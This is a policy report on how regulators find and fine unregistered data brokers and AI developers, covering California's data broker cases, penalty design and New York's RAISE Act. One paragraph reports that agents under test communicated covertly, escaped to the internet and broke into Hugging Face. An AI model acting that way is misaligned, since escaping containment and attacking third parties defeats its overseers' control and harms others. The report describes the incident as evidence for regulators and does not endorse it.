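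Sometimes a scandal brings a broker to public notice. Jerico Pictures, which traded as National Public Data, became notorious in August 2024 for a breach said to involve 2.9 billion records. CalPrivacy later fined it for failing to register for 230 days, a period that ended in mid-September 2024. Barnes & Thornburg describes the registration case as separate from the breach, and legally it was, but the publicity probably played a part in ending the default, which lasted only a few weeks after the breach made headlines. Breaches are a poor way to find unregistered brokers, because the harm has already happened by then.

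Complaints from the public, which CalPrivacy asks for, could also help. But they will probably never reveal many unregistered brokers, because people rarely know which company sold their data.

Once investigators have a name, much of the evidence comes from the company's own marketing, because even a data broker that hides from the people in its database has to tell potential customers what it sells. The findings against Cybba quote its clients' testimonials and reproduce its advertising images. CalPrivacy's *In the Matter of SalesIntel Research, Inc* (2026) quotes a client's description of a searchable "audience finder" with a huge database, and the company's boast that it is the best alternative to ZoomInfo, a larger rival. In the Datamasters case, a spreadsheet on the company's website contradicted its claim that it did no business in California.

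### Fines for wrong answers

In June 2026 CalPrivacy fined three companies that had met the January deadline but answered a question on the form incorrectly. They were WINR Data, an Australian firm that verifies people's identities, and Clarivate and its affiliate DR/Decision Resources, which license contact details for people who work in health care and the life sciences. All three had said on the form that they had sold consumers' data to, or shared it with, a "foreign actor" in the past year. The law uses that term only for the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and for organisations based in those countries or formed under their laws. None of the companies had dealt with any of these.

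WINR told the agency about its mistake on 2 April. According to CalPrivacy's *In the Matter of WinR Data Pty Ltd* (2026), the company had also registered only under its trade name and given the Dutch address of a subsidiary that wasn't a data broker. Clarivate reported its error on 26 March and blamed it on the question being new. The legislature had added the question in 2025. By then the companies couldn't correct the entries themselves, because after 31 January a broker may change only its contact details and web addresses.

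CalPrivacy fined WINR for 61 days and the other two companies for 54 days each, counting from 1 February to the day each company admitted its answers were wrong. The agency then treated their requests as applications to leave the register and rejoin it, backdated to January, so that it could replace the answers.

The Delete Act fines a broker for each day it "fails to register as required by this section", and the section requires brokers to disclose sales to foreign actors. CalPrivacy argues in *In the Matter of Clarivate Analytics (US) LLC and DR/Decision Resources LLC* (2026) that a broker that gives a false answer has therefore not registered as required. On any other reading, a broker could give false answers throughout the form and still count as properly registered.

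That argument is fair for a form full of lies, but less persuasive for a single wrong answer on an otherwise accurate form. By the same logic, a broker would owe $200 a day for misjudging which of its customers develop generative AI. Courts also tend to read penalty clauses narrowly. No court has considered the argument here, because all three companies settled and gave up their right to appeal. WINR admitted all the findings. Clarivate and its affiliate admitted the facts and accepted the rule "in general", but neither admitted nor denied that their own registrations had failed to meet it.

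In September, CalPrivacy warned brokers in Enforcement Advisory 2026-01 that the Delete Act makes no distinction between honest mistakes and deliberate misrepresentation, and offers no safe harbour. The advisory's examples show how much judgement the registration form requires. In one, a broker starts selling to foreign governments' tourism bureaus in Europe and Asia, and has to work out whether any of them counts as a foreign actor. In another, a start-up building a chatbot buys a broker's data, and the broker must decide whether the start-up is a developer of generative AI. In *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026), CalPrivacy invites the public to report entries that look false.

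Three companies misread the same question in the same way, so the form may be partly at fault. If brokers had to say whether they had sold data to a government or company in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and then say which, a broker with no such customers would notice its mistake while filling in the form.

### Whether the fines discourage corrections

The agency has a case for fining companies that confess. People rely on the entries, and any broker caught in a lie will say it made an honest mistake, which investigators would struggle to disprove. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove what the company knew. Brokers also have a reason to read the definitions before they answer. The agency gave some credit for confessing, though it didn't call it that. The wrong answers stood until at least 24 June, when the board approved the settlements. If WINR had paid for every day until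 then, its fine would have covered 144 days instead of 61.

The advisory makes that credit harder to count on. It warns of a fine for each day the wrong information appears in the register, which as written includes the days after a broker has confessed. A lawyer advising a broker in WINR's position now can't be sure that a phone call to the agency would stop the daily fines.

Suppose it would. A broker that reports an error after 61 days pays $12,200. If it keeps quiet and CalPrivacy finds the error later, it might pay for the whole year, or $73,000. On money alone, silence is cheaper if the chance of getting caught is below 12,200 ÷ 73,000, or about 17%. That break-even chance rises from about 3% on day 10 to 55% on day 200, so a company has less to gain by reporting an older mistake.

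The real chance of getting caught is probably well below 17%. The board's list of decisions from July 2025 to August 2026 includes only these three false-entry cases, and all three companies had turned themselves in.

The three companies had another reason to come forward, because their mistakes made them look worse than they were. No broker wants a public register to show that it sold Americans' data to China or Russia. A company that wrongly answered "no" would look better than it should and could leave the entry alone. Fining companies that volunteer corrections therefore does the most damage when it discourages those whose false answers hide something, since the state most needs their corrections. Barnes & Thornburg call the June fines a warning for brokers that discover mistakes in these disclosures, and some clients will surely conclude that it's better not to check their answers.

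A better rule would let companies correct any answer at any time, with the old answer and the date of the change left visible. A company would pay no fine for an honest mistake if it reported the mistake before the agency asked about it and within, say, 30 days of discovering it. If the agency found the error first, or could show that the company had known, the full fine would apply. Some companies would lie about when they discovered a mistake, but that seems a smaller problem than discouraging companies from reporting errors at all.

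This matters more for AI developers, whose filings may depend on estimates. Suppose a developer estimates that its largest training run used 9 × 10^25 operations, so it doesn't register in New York. Three months later, an engineer includes the part of the run that crashed and gets 1.1 × 10^26. If the higher count is right, the developer has been operating unlawfully since the day it should have filed, and the fine it faces if it comes forward grows daily. A grace period for developers that revise their counts would add more companies to the register than it would excuse from fines.

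### Finding AI developers that have released a model

New York's law covers a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. DIGIT's first task in January will be to check the register for those companies, which an official can do in a morning. Finding companies near the thresholds will be harder, but there are three good sources for those that have released a model.

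The obvious place to start is public databases of AI models, such as Epoch AI's, which includes estimates of training compute. If a developer has disclosed its model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can estimate the compute at six operations per parameter per token. Otherwise researchers have to infer it from the chips the developer used or the model's performance. Suppose an estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. A model listed at 5 × 10^25 operations might then have used anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, which could put it on either side of the threshold. Such an estimate would justify sending the developer a letter but not imposing a fine. With that margin, DIGIT should write to the developer of every model listed above about 3.3 × 10^25.

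The letter should require a signed answer that gives the developer's own compute and revenue figures, so that investigators have statements to check. In the Datamasters case, each explanation the company offered gave investigators a contradiction to pursue.

DIGIT can use company filings to check the revenue test. Publicly traded companies publish their audited revenue and a list of their significant subsidiaries every year, so DIGIT can see whether a small laboratory belongs to a rich parent company. Private companies disclose much less. When they raise money in the United States, they usually file a short notice called Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of the first sale. It lists the company's name, address, directors and the amount it is raising. It also has a field for the company's revenue range, which the company can decline to give. Cloud companies'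 filings sometimes name their largest customers, as CoreWeave's did with OpenAI before CoreWeave's shares began trading in 2025.

Other governments' lists are less helpful than they were for data brokers. Illinois will have a register from January, and California receives risk summaries from large frontier developers, but both states define those developers almost exactly as New York does. A company that has convinced itself it falls outside one law will conclude the same about the other two, so the three lists could match and still omit it. The same problem made the capture-recapture estimates for data brokers too low. The European Commission's list of models with systemic risk is a better check because its threshold is ten times lower, so a company can be on it without conceding that New York's law applies to it. DIGIT could ask every developer that is on the European list but not on DIGIT's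 to explain why.

### Finding developers that release nothing

None of these lists is likely to include a company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own use. Such a company has no product for a database to record, no customers, and perhaps no duty to tell the European Commission. That makes it harder to find than an unregistered data broker, which has to advertise.

A secretive laboratory still has to raise money, recruit people and obtain chips, and each of these leaves traces. A Form D notice for $2 billion from a company with no product is a good reason to write to it, and so is a run of advertisements for engineers who have managed clusters of 50,000 chips. Neither proves that the company has trained anything. Reports from cloud operators would be stronger evidence, at least for laboratories that rent their chips.

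A company's employees know the most about what it has trained. A run of 10^26 operations takes a team of engineers, so dozens of people are likely to know about it. Spangler reports that in September 2026 New York's Attorney General publicised a portal for technology workers with information about dangerous or illegal AI development. Whether the portal produces evidence about registration will depend partly on how it describes the information it is for. An engineer may think whistleblowing means revealing a danger, and so not report that the company failed to file a form. The Attorney General could add questions to the portal about whether the person's employer has trained a model above the threshold and whether the employer appears on DIGIT's list.

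Legal protection for employees also varies. The special protections for frontier developers' staff in California's SB 53 mainly benefit people who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The people who know a developer's compute total or its affiliates' revenue may instead run the cluster or work in accounts. A registration law should protect anyone who reports a missing or false filing, including contractors.

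Incidents can expose a model that nobody outside the company knew about. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents with the usual safeguards switched off. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. Narayan recounts that the agents found a way to communicate with one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was already well known, but if an obscure laboratory's agents had done the same, the victim's investigation might have been the first sign that the laboratory had a frontier model.

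New York's duty to report critical safety incidents also covers frontier developers too small to register, as EconoTimes notes. DIGIT should compare each report with the register, because if an unlisted company files one, DIGIT knows it is a frontier developer and only has to check whether its revenue is high enough to require registration. But a company hiding from the register may well not report incidents either, so reports from victims matter more. Even then, there may be little evidence. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws make developers report incidents without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. Requiring developers to keep their training and compute records for five years would help with both incidents and registration.

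The last source is rival developers, which hire from one another and compete for the same chips. In New York, each of them also pays more when another stays off the register. But they may exaggerate to make trouble for a competitor, so DIGIT should treat a tip as a reason to ask questions.

| Source | Developer with a released model | Developer that releases nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
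| Model databases | Usually | No | Compute figures are often guesses |
| Company filings | Good on revenue and ownership | May show money raised | Private companies file little |
| Other governments' lists | Often | Only if it has filed elsewhere | Similar definitions omit the same companies |
| Incident reports | Sometimes | Only after something goes wrong | The developer may not report |
| Employees | Yes | Yes | Someone has to take the risk |
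| Rivals | Yes | Sometimes | They have a motive to exaggerate |
| Cloud operators' reports | Yes | If it rents chips | High usage doesn't prove training |

Registered developers' filings are easier to check, because New York's form requires little information. DIGIT can compare business names with the state's corporate records and call the three contacts to see whether they answer. Ownership is harder to check. If a private developer leaves out an investor with a 6% stake, DIGIT probably won't find out unless the investor has announced it.

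### New York's capacity

DIGIT is tiny. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, seven weeks before the register opened. Gilman is a technology lawyer who ran compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches the subject at Fordham University. The office will keep the register, receive incident reports and quarterly risk assessments, write annual reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law.

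Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, six weeks before the law takes effect. EconoTimes reports that James chose Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead the unit, which was still hiring. The unit will pursue breaches of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in the office and develop policy proposals.

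The two offices divide enforcement. DIGIT can penalise certain failures to file a disclosure statement or pay an assessment. The Attorney General can sue large frontier developers that fail to submit required reports, or that make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. DIGIT seems to be responsible for finding unregistered developers, but the whistleblower portal belongs to the Attorney General. Unless the two offices agree to share names, a tip about a missing company could reach the Attorney General's lawyers and never get to DIGIT.

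Two or three staff are plenty for checking the well-known developers. To check those near the thresholds, DIGIT needs somebody who can judge from a company's account of its training runs whether the compute figure is plausible, which is not a lawyer's skill. Such people are expensive, and the developers want to hire them too. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's law leaves companies to manage their own risks but lets the state verify their claims, and that California will have to get better at evaluating models. The report's contributors illustrate the hiring problem. According to its notes on them, one writer has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

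Money should be less of an obstacle, because developers pay for DIGIT through their assessments and it doesn't have to compete with schools and hospitals for state funding. New York already funds much of its financial regulation this way. But registered companies pay for the search for unregistered ones, and they may object if it costs a lot and finds nobody. The state will probably also have to cover the first months, before developers receive their first bills.

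A regulator may have staff to do these checks and still not do them thoroughly. New York City's consumer department missed most of the possible breaches of the city's hiring-tool law that auditors later found. DIGIT could guard against this by publishing each year how many companies it wrote to, how many claimed to be exempt and how many of those it then required to register. It wouldn't need to name the companies.

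### Sharing between states

States can work together on this. Narayan proposes that New York share developers' confidential safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. DIGIT is a natural starting point because it belongs to the Department of Financial Services, and Narayan argues that New York could share the reports without new legislation.

The states that need the reports most may have trouble getting access to the platform. California's frontier AI filings go to the Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois's go to an emergency management agency. Neither is a financial regulator, so the platform's owners would presumably have to admit them. Confidentiality is also a problem, because New York's freedom of information exemption for these reports wouldn't cover a copy held in Illinois, which would fall under Illinois's public records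 law. Each receiving state would have to confirm that it could keep the documents secret before New York sent any.

Privacy regulators offer a looser model. In 2025, CalPrivacy helped launch the Consortium of Privacy Regulators, through which states cooperate on investigations. Oregon was among its first members, but Texas and Vermont were not.

For registration, the states could start with much less than either. California could tell New York whenever an incident report or risk summary comes from a company that isn't on New York's published list, and New York could do the same for Illinois. They would need to share only the company's name, which is rarely secret, and a monthly email would be enough. The exchange would also cover frontier developers with too little revenue to register.

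## Setting penalties for failing to register

Some unregistered companies will register as soon as an agency finds them and sends a letter. The penalty matters for those that won't, and for companies still deciding whether to come forward. All four data broker laws fine unregistered brokers by the day, and New York will do the same to AI developers. But three of the four have capped the total at $10,000 a year.

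### Daily fines and yearly caps

California fines data brokers that fail to register $200 a day, with no upper limit. They also owe the registration fees they should have paid and the agency's reasonable expenses, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. In Texas the fine is at least $100 a day plus unpaid fees, but the total cannot exceed $10,000 in any 12 months, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 509.008* (2023). Oregon charges $500 a day, up to $10,000 in a calendar year, according to Public.Law's *ORS 646A.593*. Vermont's fine is $50 a day, up to $10,000 a year, but the Vermont General Assembly has voted to replace it with an uncapped fine of $200 a day from 1 January 2027.

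| State | Daily fine | Maximum fine for a full year | Day on which the fine stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $200 | $73,000 | Never |
| Texas | At least $100 | $10,000, including unpaid fees | 97 |
| Oregon | $500 | $10,000 | 20 |
| Vermont until 2027 | $50 | $10,000 | 200 |
| Vermont from 2027 | $200 | $73,000 | Never |

Oregon has the highest daily fine, but that fine also reaches its yearly maximum soonest. A broker that is unregistered from 1 January owes $10,000 by 20 January and nothing more for the rest of the year. If the state finds the broker in March, the fine gives the broker no reason to register before the next January.

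Caps protect small brokers from ruinous fines, especially when the state takes a year to notice that they haven't registered. A legislature could keep that protection by capping only the fines that accumulate before the agency's first letter. After the letter, daily fines would accumulate without a cap, because a company that ignores it can no longer claim it didn't know it had to register.

A low cap also discourages enforcement. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Texas law, according to that office, and doing so requires a lawsuit. The court can award legal fees, but few officials would put a $10,000 case ahead of their other work. CalPrivacy can fine a broker through its own administrative process, which is cheaper than a lawsuit.

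Vermont's new law also has separate penalties for incomplete and incorrect filings. A broker that leaves out required information has 30 days to add it after discovering or being told of the omission, and then pays $1,000 a day. A broker that files materially incorrect information owes $25,000 immediately, the same as the penalty for going unregistered for 125 days. A broker that is unsure of an answer is therefore safer leaving it blank, although blanks have already made some of California's figures hard to use. Giving brokers the same 30 days to correct wrong answers would remove that incentive.

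### S&P Global and National Public Data

S&P Global, which sells financial data and credit ratings, wrongly believed it was registered. The California Privacy Protection Agency still fined it $200 for each of the 313 days it was unregistered, a total of $62,600 (*In the Matter of S&P Global Inc*, 2025).

S&P Global's revenue was about $14.2 billion in 2024, so the fine was around 0.0004% of a year's revenue. The same fine would be 0.24% of annual revenue for a broker that took in $26.6 million, just enough to meet California's size test.

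National Public Data, known for its 2024 data breach, registered only after investigators contacted it. It didn't contest the charges, so the board of California's privacy agency issued a default order for $46,000, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. The fine covered 230 days of failing to register. The company had filed for bankruptcy in October 2024, so California may never have collected the money.

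S&P Global's fine was larger because its lapse lasted longer. California bases fines on the number of days a company goes unregistered, regardless of its size, the sensitivity of its data or whether it cooperated. This makes fines predictable, but a company that forgot to file a form can be fined more for failing to register than a company at the centre of a huge data breach.

CalPrivacy can't change the daily rate, but it has some room to negotiate settlements. LocateSmarter's fine doesn't cover about 37 of the days it was unregistered. In the S&P Global and LocateSmarter settlements, each side paid its own legal costs, although the statute lets the agency recover its expenses. A company that fights a case and loses could owe more.

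### Liability without fault

Wyrick Robbins cites the S&P Global case as an example of strict liability, since CalPrivacy didn't have to show that anyone had been careless or dishonest.

The best argument for strict liability is that registration is easy and only the company can make sure it happens. S&P Global could have avoided the problem by checking for a confirmation. The settlement gave it 90 days to adopt written procedures for registering on time, which it might not have done after just a reminder. Strict liability also means that investigators don't have to search a broker's emails for the sake of a $50,000 fine to disprove its claim that it forgot.

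The main argument against it is that it's unfair, since a company that made a clerical error pays at the same rate as one that was hiding. Daily fines make this worse when the agency is slow to act. S&P Global would have owed only a few thousand dollars if someone had emailed it in February. Fines go into the fund that pays for the register, which gives the agency a small financial reason to wait, but this is unlikely to affect its decisions much. Seven of the fines for missed deadlines, including S&P Global's, total about $330,000, while the register and DROP cost around $6 million a year.

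Strict liability is harder to defend when a company can't be sure the law covers it. Eskdale, the invented developer that added training to another company's model, can reasonably argue that it doesn't have to register in New York. If a court eventually disagrees, Eskdale could owe $1,000 for every day since the act took effect. Legislatures could keep strict liability for missed deadlines but impose no penalty for the days before the agency rejects an exemption claim, as long as the company filed the claim on time and gave accurate figures. That would also give companies a reason to file exemption claims.

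### When staying unregistered pays

On money alone, a broker gains by staying off the register when:

cost of registering > chance of detection × bill if detected

A company that registers pays the fee plus the cost of any duties that follow, while a company caught unregistered pays the fine plus the unpaid fee. The table assumes a fine of $200 a day for 250 days, the period California's fines typically cover. The last column shows how likely detection has to be before registering is cheaper than not registering.

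| Situation in California | Cost of registering | Bill if detected | Break-even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 fee | $400 | $50,400 | 0.8% |
| 2026 fee | $6,000 | $56,000 | 11% |
| 2027 fee | $9,500 | $59,500 | 16% |
| 2026 fee and $50,000 of deletion work | $56,000 | $56,000 | 100% |
| The same, with DROP fines for 1,000 people over 30 days | $56,000 | $6,056,000 | 0.9% |

California has raised its fee from $400 to $9,500 without changing the fine, so the chance of being fined at which registering and not registering cost the same has risen twentyfold. The actual chance seems to be lower than this break-even level. CalPrivacy has announced fines against about 4% of the brokers estimated to be missing from the register in April 2025. With a 4% chance of being fined, a broker that skipped the $6,600 fee that year faced an expected bill of about $2,300. At the same detection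 rate, the fine would have to be about $900 a day to make paying the 2027 fee the cheaper choice.

Yet more than 500 brokers registered in 2025. Some probably overestimated the risk, and others have lawyers who won't let them ignore a legal duty or customers who ask whether they comply. The calculation better predicts what small brokers without such lawyers or customers will do.

A capped fine can be enough when registering is cheap. Registering saves a broker money if its chance of being fined is above 3% in Texas, where the fee is $300, or above 6% in Oregon, where it's $600. Both states are weak on detection, since there is little public sign that either fines brokers just for failing to register.

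### How DROP changes the calculation

Registering in California costs more than the fee, because brokers also have to delete data through DROP. The $50,000 in the table is an invented figure for staff, software and lost sales. With that included, a broker facing only the registration fine would save no money by registering, even if the agency were certain to find it.

The deletion fine changes this, because a broker that fails to delete as required owes $200 per request per day. In Barnes & Thornburg's example, a broker that failed to delete the records of 5,000 people who had asked for deletion would owe another $1 million each day. The statute applies this fine to any broker "required to register", so a broker can't escape it by staying off the register. When CalPrivacy fined SalesIntel, it pointed out that brokers' exposure is growing now that DROP requests are being processed.

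It is unclear whether California will ever collect fines this large. The agency would have to show that the broker held data on particular people who had asked for deletion, which is difficult if the broker never connected to the platform. The US Constitution also forbids excessive fines, and the Supreme Court held in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that this ban applies to the states. A broker with revenue of $2 million would probably challenge a $6 million fine as excessive. According to Cybersecurity Law Report, brokers have asked CalPrivacy to limit enforcement during DROP's first year. Legislators, meanwhile, have shortened the cycle for processing requests from 45 days to 30.

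Even so, the fine doesn't have to reach millions to work. If the broker in the table expected to settle for $500,000, its break-even chance would be about 11%. The threat of a larger fine is probably most useful in negotiations, because a broker that might owe millions has a strong reason to accept a smaller fine and start deleting data.

### New York's $1,000 a day

Section 1428 of New York's law lets DIGIT fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, and recover the unpaid assessments. The section doesn't require DIGIT to prove fault, but the penalty is discretionary (the office "may" impose it), so DIGIT can excuse an honest lapse, which California's wording doesn't clearly allow. DIGIT could also use the broad rulemaking power that Davis Wright Tremaine describes to explain in advance when it will excuse a lapse.

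A penalty of $1,000 a day adds up to $365,000 over a full year. That's 0.07% of revenue for a developer at the registration threshold of $500 million in revenue, and less than 0.002% for Ashdown, the invented laboratory with revenue of $20 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, or $365,000 about every 33 seconds.

The fine may be smaller than the cost of registering. If each developer's share of the state's costs were $500,000, a developer that failed to register for a year would owe $865,000 if DIGIT detected it. Registering would be cheaper only if the chance of detection was above 58%. The fine hardly matters for OpenAI or Google, whose chance of detection is practically 100%, but it does for a developer near the thresholds that has released nothing, whose chance may be far below 58%.

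A large developer could also openly refuse to register and simply pay the fine, for instance to keep its list of owners from the state. But every day it operated without a filing, it would be publicly breaking the ban on doing so. New York's Attorney General has a general power under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law to ask a court to stop persistent illegality in business, and a year of open refusal would be a fairly strong case for using it.

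### Whether the Attorney General's penalties apply

The RAISE Act has much larger penalties in a different section. New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) lets the Attorney General sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. One ground is that the developer "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document" that the article requires. The wording doesn't settle whether a missing disclosure statement counts.

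The argument that it does is straightforward. The registration section is in the same article, the disclosure statement is a document, and a company files it by sending it to DIGIT. The daily fine in the registration section is also "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the article, so the legislature must have expected some overlap.

A developer would reply that the legislature meant different things by "filed" in the registration section and "transmit" elsewhere. Registration also has its own penalty, and courts often assume that a specific penalty displaces a general one. The phrase "in addition to" considerably weakens that second argument, and the Attorney General's reading is probably better. But no court has considered it, and judges tend to resolve doubts about penalties in the defendant's favour. Other states copying the law should write "publish, transmit or file".

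If the larger penalty applies, a developer that stayed off the register for the first year could owe up to $1.365 million, plus its assessment. With a $500,000 assessment, the break-even chance of detection would fall from 58% to 27%. These figures count a missing statement as one violation, however long the statement is missing, which seems the natural reading. Only DIGIT's penalty covers failure to pay the assessment, because that isn't a failure to send a document.

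The legislature first chose much higher penalties. The version reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026) allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and let the Attorney General ask for an injunction, but it did not create a register. The amended section has no injunction clause, so the state must rely on its general powers if it wants to stop a developer. California's frontier AI law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so New York is still stricter with repeat offenders.

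### EU fines and fines based on revenue

The EU's fines can be much larger. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can incur this fine by failing to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, or by giving incomplete or misleading answers to its questions.

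| Annual revenue | New York's daily fine for a year | Highest EU fine |
|---|---|---|
| None | Developer doesn't have to register | €15 million |
| $500 million | $365,000 | €15 million |
| $20 billion | $365,000 | $600 million |
| $350 billion | $365,000 | $10.5 billion |

The EU figures are maximums, and the Commission must weigh how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so a fine for late notification is unlikely to be close to $600 million. The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a developer that carefully estimated its compute but got it wrong has a defence it wouldn't have in California. The Commission has only had the power to impose these fines since August 2026, so there is no record yet of how much it fines developers for failing to notify.

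A US state could scale its fine without going that far. Suppose the daily fine were $1,000 or 0.001% of the group's annual revenue, whichever was higher. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would owe $5,000 a day and Ashdown would owe $200,000. Over a year, each would owe about 0.4% of its revenue. A developer with investors but no customers, if the law covered it, would owe only the minimum, so the state could base the fine on annual spending for such companies.

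Scaling the fine to revenue has limited value, though. Its main purpose is to stop a large developer from paying the fine to keep its information secret. A rich company's failure to register does no more harm than a poor company's, and the richest developers are the easiest to find. The state would also need to know the company's revenue, which a private developer may not publish.

### Orders to close and suspended registrations

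For a small data broker, closing can be far more serious than a fine. Background Alert, a people-search company, had promoted its ability to dig up "scary" amounts of information about people. In 2025 it agreed with California's agency, CalPrivacy, to shut down until 2028 or pay $50,000. CalPrivacy calls this "a steep fine", but a broker would owe the same amount for 250 days off the register, so the penalty for breaking the agreement was fairly low. The order against Datamasters was narrower, as it stopped the company from selling Californians' data but let it go on trading elsewhere.

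Orders like these work on companies that a state can do without. A governor is unlikely to shut down a leading AI developer over a missing form, particularly when hospitals, banks and state offices use its models, and the developer knows this. A more believable order would set a deadline to file and, if the developer missed it, bar it from releasing new models in the state while letting it continue to serve existing customers.

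Oregon can also suspend or terminate a broker's registration for breaking its filing rules, according to Justia's *Oregon Administrative Rules*. Since brokers may not trade in the state without a registration, this is a serious threat to one that has filed false information, but it has no effect on one that never registered. Suspension also removes a company from the list while people may still need to find it, so the register should keep suspended brokers listed and mark them as suspended.

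### Adding charges under other laws

LocateSmarter's failure to register led to a larger fine for its opt-out process. The company sells names, Social Security numbers and other personal details, and flags people who have filed lawsuits as "litigious". It required Californians to enter their address and the last four digits of their Social Security number before they could opt out. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *In the Matter of LocateSmarter, LLC* (2026) imposed a $79,890 fine for that requirement and a $30,600 fine for failing to register, plus the $6,000 registration fee.

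The privacy fine is exactly 30 times $2,663, the maximum for an unintentional violation of the state's general privacy law. The agency may have counted about 30 violations, although the order doesn't explain the figure. CalPrivacy (2026) describes the case as its first against a data broker under both laws, and its head of enforcement said the agency considers several laws to find "the best fit". Brokers can no longer assume that an investigation into a missing registration will cover only registration. In *California’s DROP Era Enforcement Begins* (2026), Frankfurt Kurnit considers the case more instructive than Cybba's simple late registration.

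Added charges could matter more for AI developers. A company hiding from New York's register probably won't publish a safety framework or send the state its quarterly risk summaries either, since both would reveal that the law covers it. If each missing document were a separate violation, a missing framework and four missing summaries could cost up to $13 million in the first year. That's 2.6% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and about 36 times the total from a year of daily fines. A court might decide that the higher rate for later violations applies only after the state has won one case, which would lower the maximum to $5 million.

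Stacked penalties, like strict liability, have the weakness of punishing honest mistakes. A developer that honestly believes the law doesn't cover it will file none of the required documents, so one misreading could produce five violations. The Attorney General decides how much to seek based on severity, and a developer's openness about its reasoning should count in its favour.

### Publicity

S&P Global's customers need to trust the information it sells, so a public finding that it broke a data law may have hurt it more than the $62,600 fine. CalPrivacy names the companies it fines in its announcements and repeats some of the names long afterward. Its September 2026 notice about false entries still listed Background Alert among its recent actions, more than 18 months after that company's settlement.

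Publicity costs the state almost nothing and works best on companies with a reputation to protect, which most frontier developers have. It won't do much to a little-known people-search website that can reopen under another name. DIGIT will publish the names of developers that have filed, and journalists will quickly notice if a famous one is missing. DIGIT should be more careful about publishing a list of companies it suspects of failing to register, because some will be lawfully exempt. It would avoid most mistakes by first writing to each company and waiting 30 days for an answer.

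### Making customers check

Hadfield and colleagues propose a ban on using unregistered models, which would hurt a developer with customers far more than New York's fine. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so losing one day's sales would cost it more than 1,300 times the daily fine.

Much of the harm from a ban on using unregistered models would fall on customers. If a developer failed to complete its renewal, as S&P Global did, a hospital using its model might have to stop immediately. The proposal would also bar individuals from using unregistered models, but a state seems unlikely to prosecute someone for asking a chatbot about a recipe. A workable version would apply only to businesses and public bodies, and give them perhaps 90 days to change suppliers after a model left the register.

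A developer that uses its model only internally has no customers to lose, so the state would need some control over the developer's chips to penalize it. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), a proposed second New York law could limit the computing resources that AI companies use, and would require audits by state-licensed auditors. If legislators give the state power over computing resources, they could forbid cloud companies to rent large clusters to a developer that has ignored an order to register. That would be a drastic penalty for failing to register, so it would make sense only as a last resort.

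### Developers abroad

New York can fine a developer in another country, but it may struggle to collect. If the developer ignores the case, DIGIT can proceed in its absence, much as California did with National Public Data. To collect, the state needs assets that an American court can reach, because courts in most countries won't enforce a foreign government's fines.

Many foreign companies will pay anyway because they want American customers. WINR Data, for example, is Australian and settled with CalPrivacy. A foreign AI developer that sells access in New York would have a similar reason to pay. The state could also ask a court to seize payments that New York customers owe the developer, although that would be a lot of work for a $365,000 fine.

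Penalties are hardest to enforce against a developer that earns nothing in the United States. It might release its model for anyone to download, and American companies might then run it on their own computers. New York could still argue that the developer deployed the model in the state, but a larger fine would make no difference because there would be no office, bank account or customer payments to seize.

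A state could require companies that host the model and offer it commercially to tell DIGIT who made it. DIGIT could try to apply New York's existing fine, which covers "any person", to a cloud company hosting a foreign model, but it seems unfair to fine a host for not filing a form that only the developer can submit. A separate reporting duty for hosts would be clearer.

The EU requires providers from outside the bloc to appoint a representative inside it before they put a general-purpose model on the market, unless the model is open-source and doesn't pose a systemic risk. A US state could require foreign developers to name someone in the state who can receive legal papers. New York's three contacts don't have to be able to do this. A state could also require a bond like Vermont's $20,000 one, which the state can claim against if a broker doesn't pay a fine. Both measures help only with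 companies that register and later break the rules, because a developer that never registers will have neither a representative nor a bond.

### What followed California's fines

Most of the companies that CalPrivacy contacted registered before it fined them. S&P Global, National Public Data, Accurate Append, Datamasters and Cybba all did so once an investigation had begun, and Cybba also registered on time the following year. This is good evidence that contact from an agency gets the companies it reaches to register. It's weaker evidence that the fine itself does, although the companies might have ignored a letter from an agency that couldn't fine them.

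The effect on companies that the agency hasn't contacted is much less certain. California's register grew as the fines mounted, which is consistent with deterrence but doesn't prove it, because so much else was changing at the same time. Some law firms cited the fines when warning clients, so part of the fines' effect may have come through legal advice.

Some brokers don't notice fines against other brokers or aren't deterred by them. LocateSmarter missed the January 2026 deadline more than a year after the agency's first settlements and a month after the orders against S&P Global and Datamasters.

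CalPrivacy could test whether the threat of a fine makes companies register. It could write to 200 companies that look like unregistered brokers and tell a random half of them the fine they have already built up. If 60 of the companies told about their fine registered within two months, compared with 40 of the others, the threat of the fine would probably account for most of the difference. The experiment would cost little more than the letters, which the agency has good reason to send anyway. New York has too few developers for such a test.
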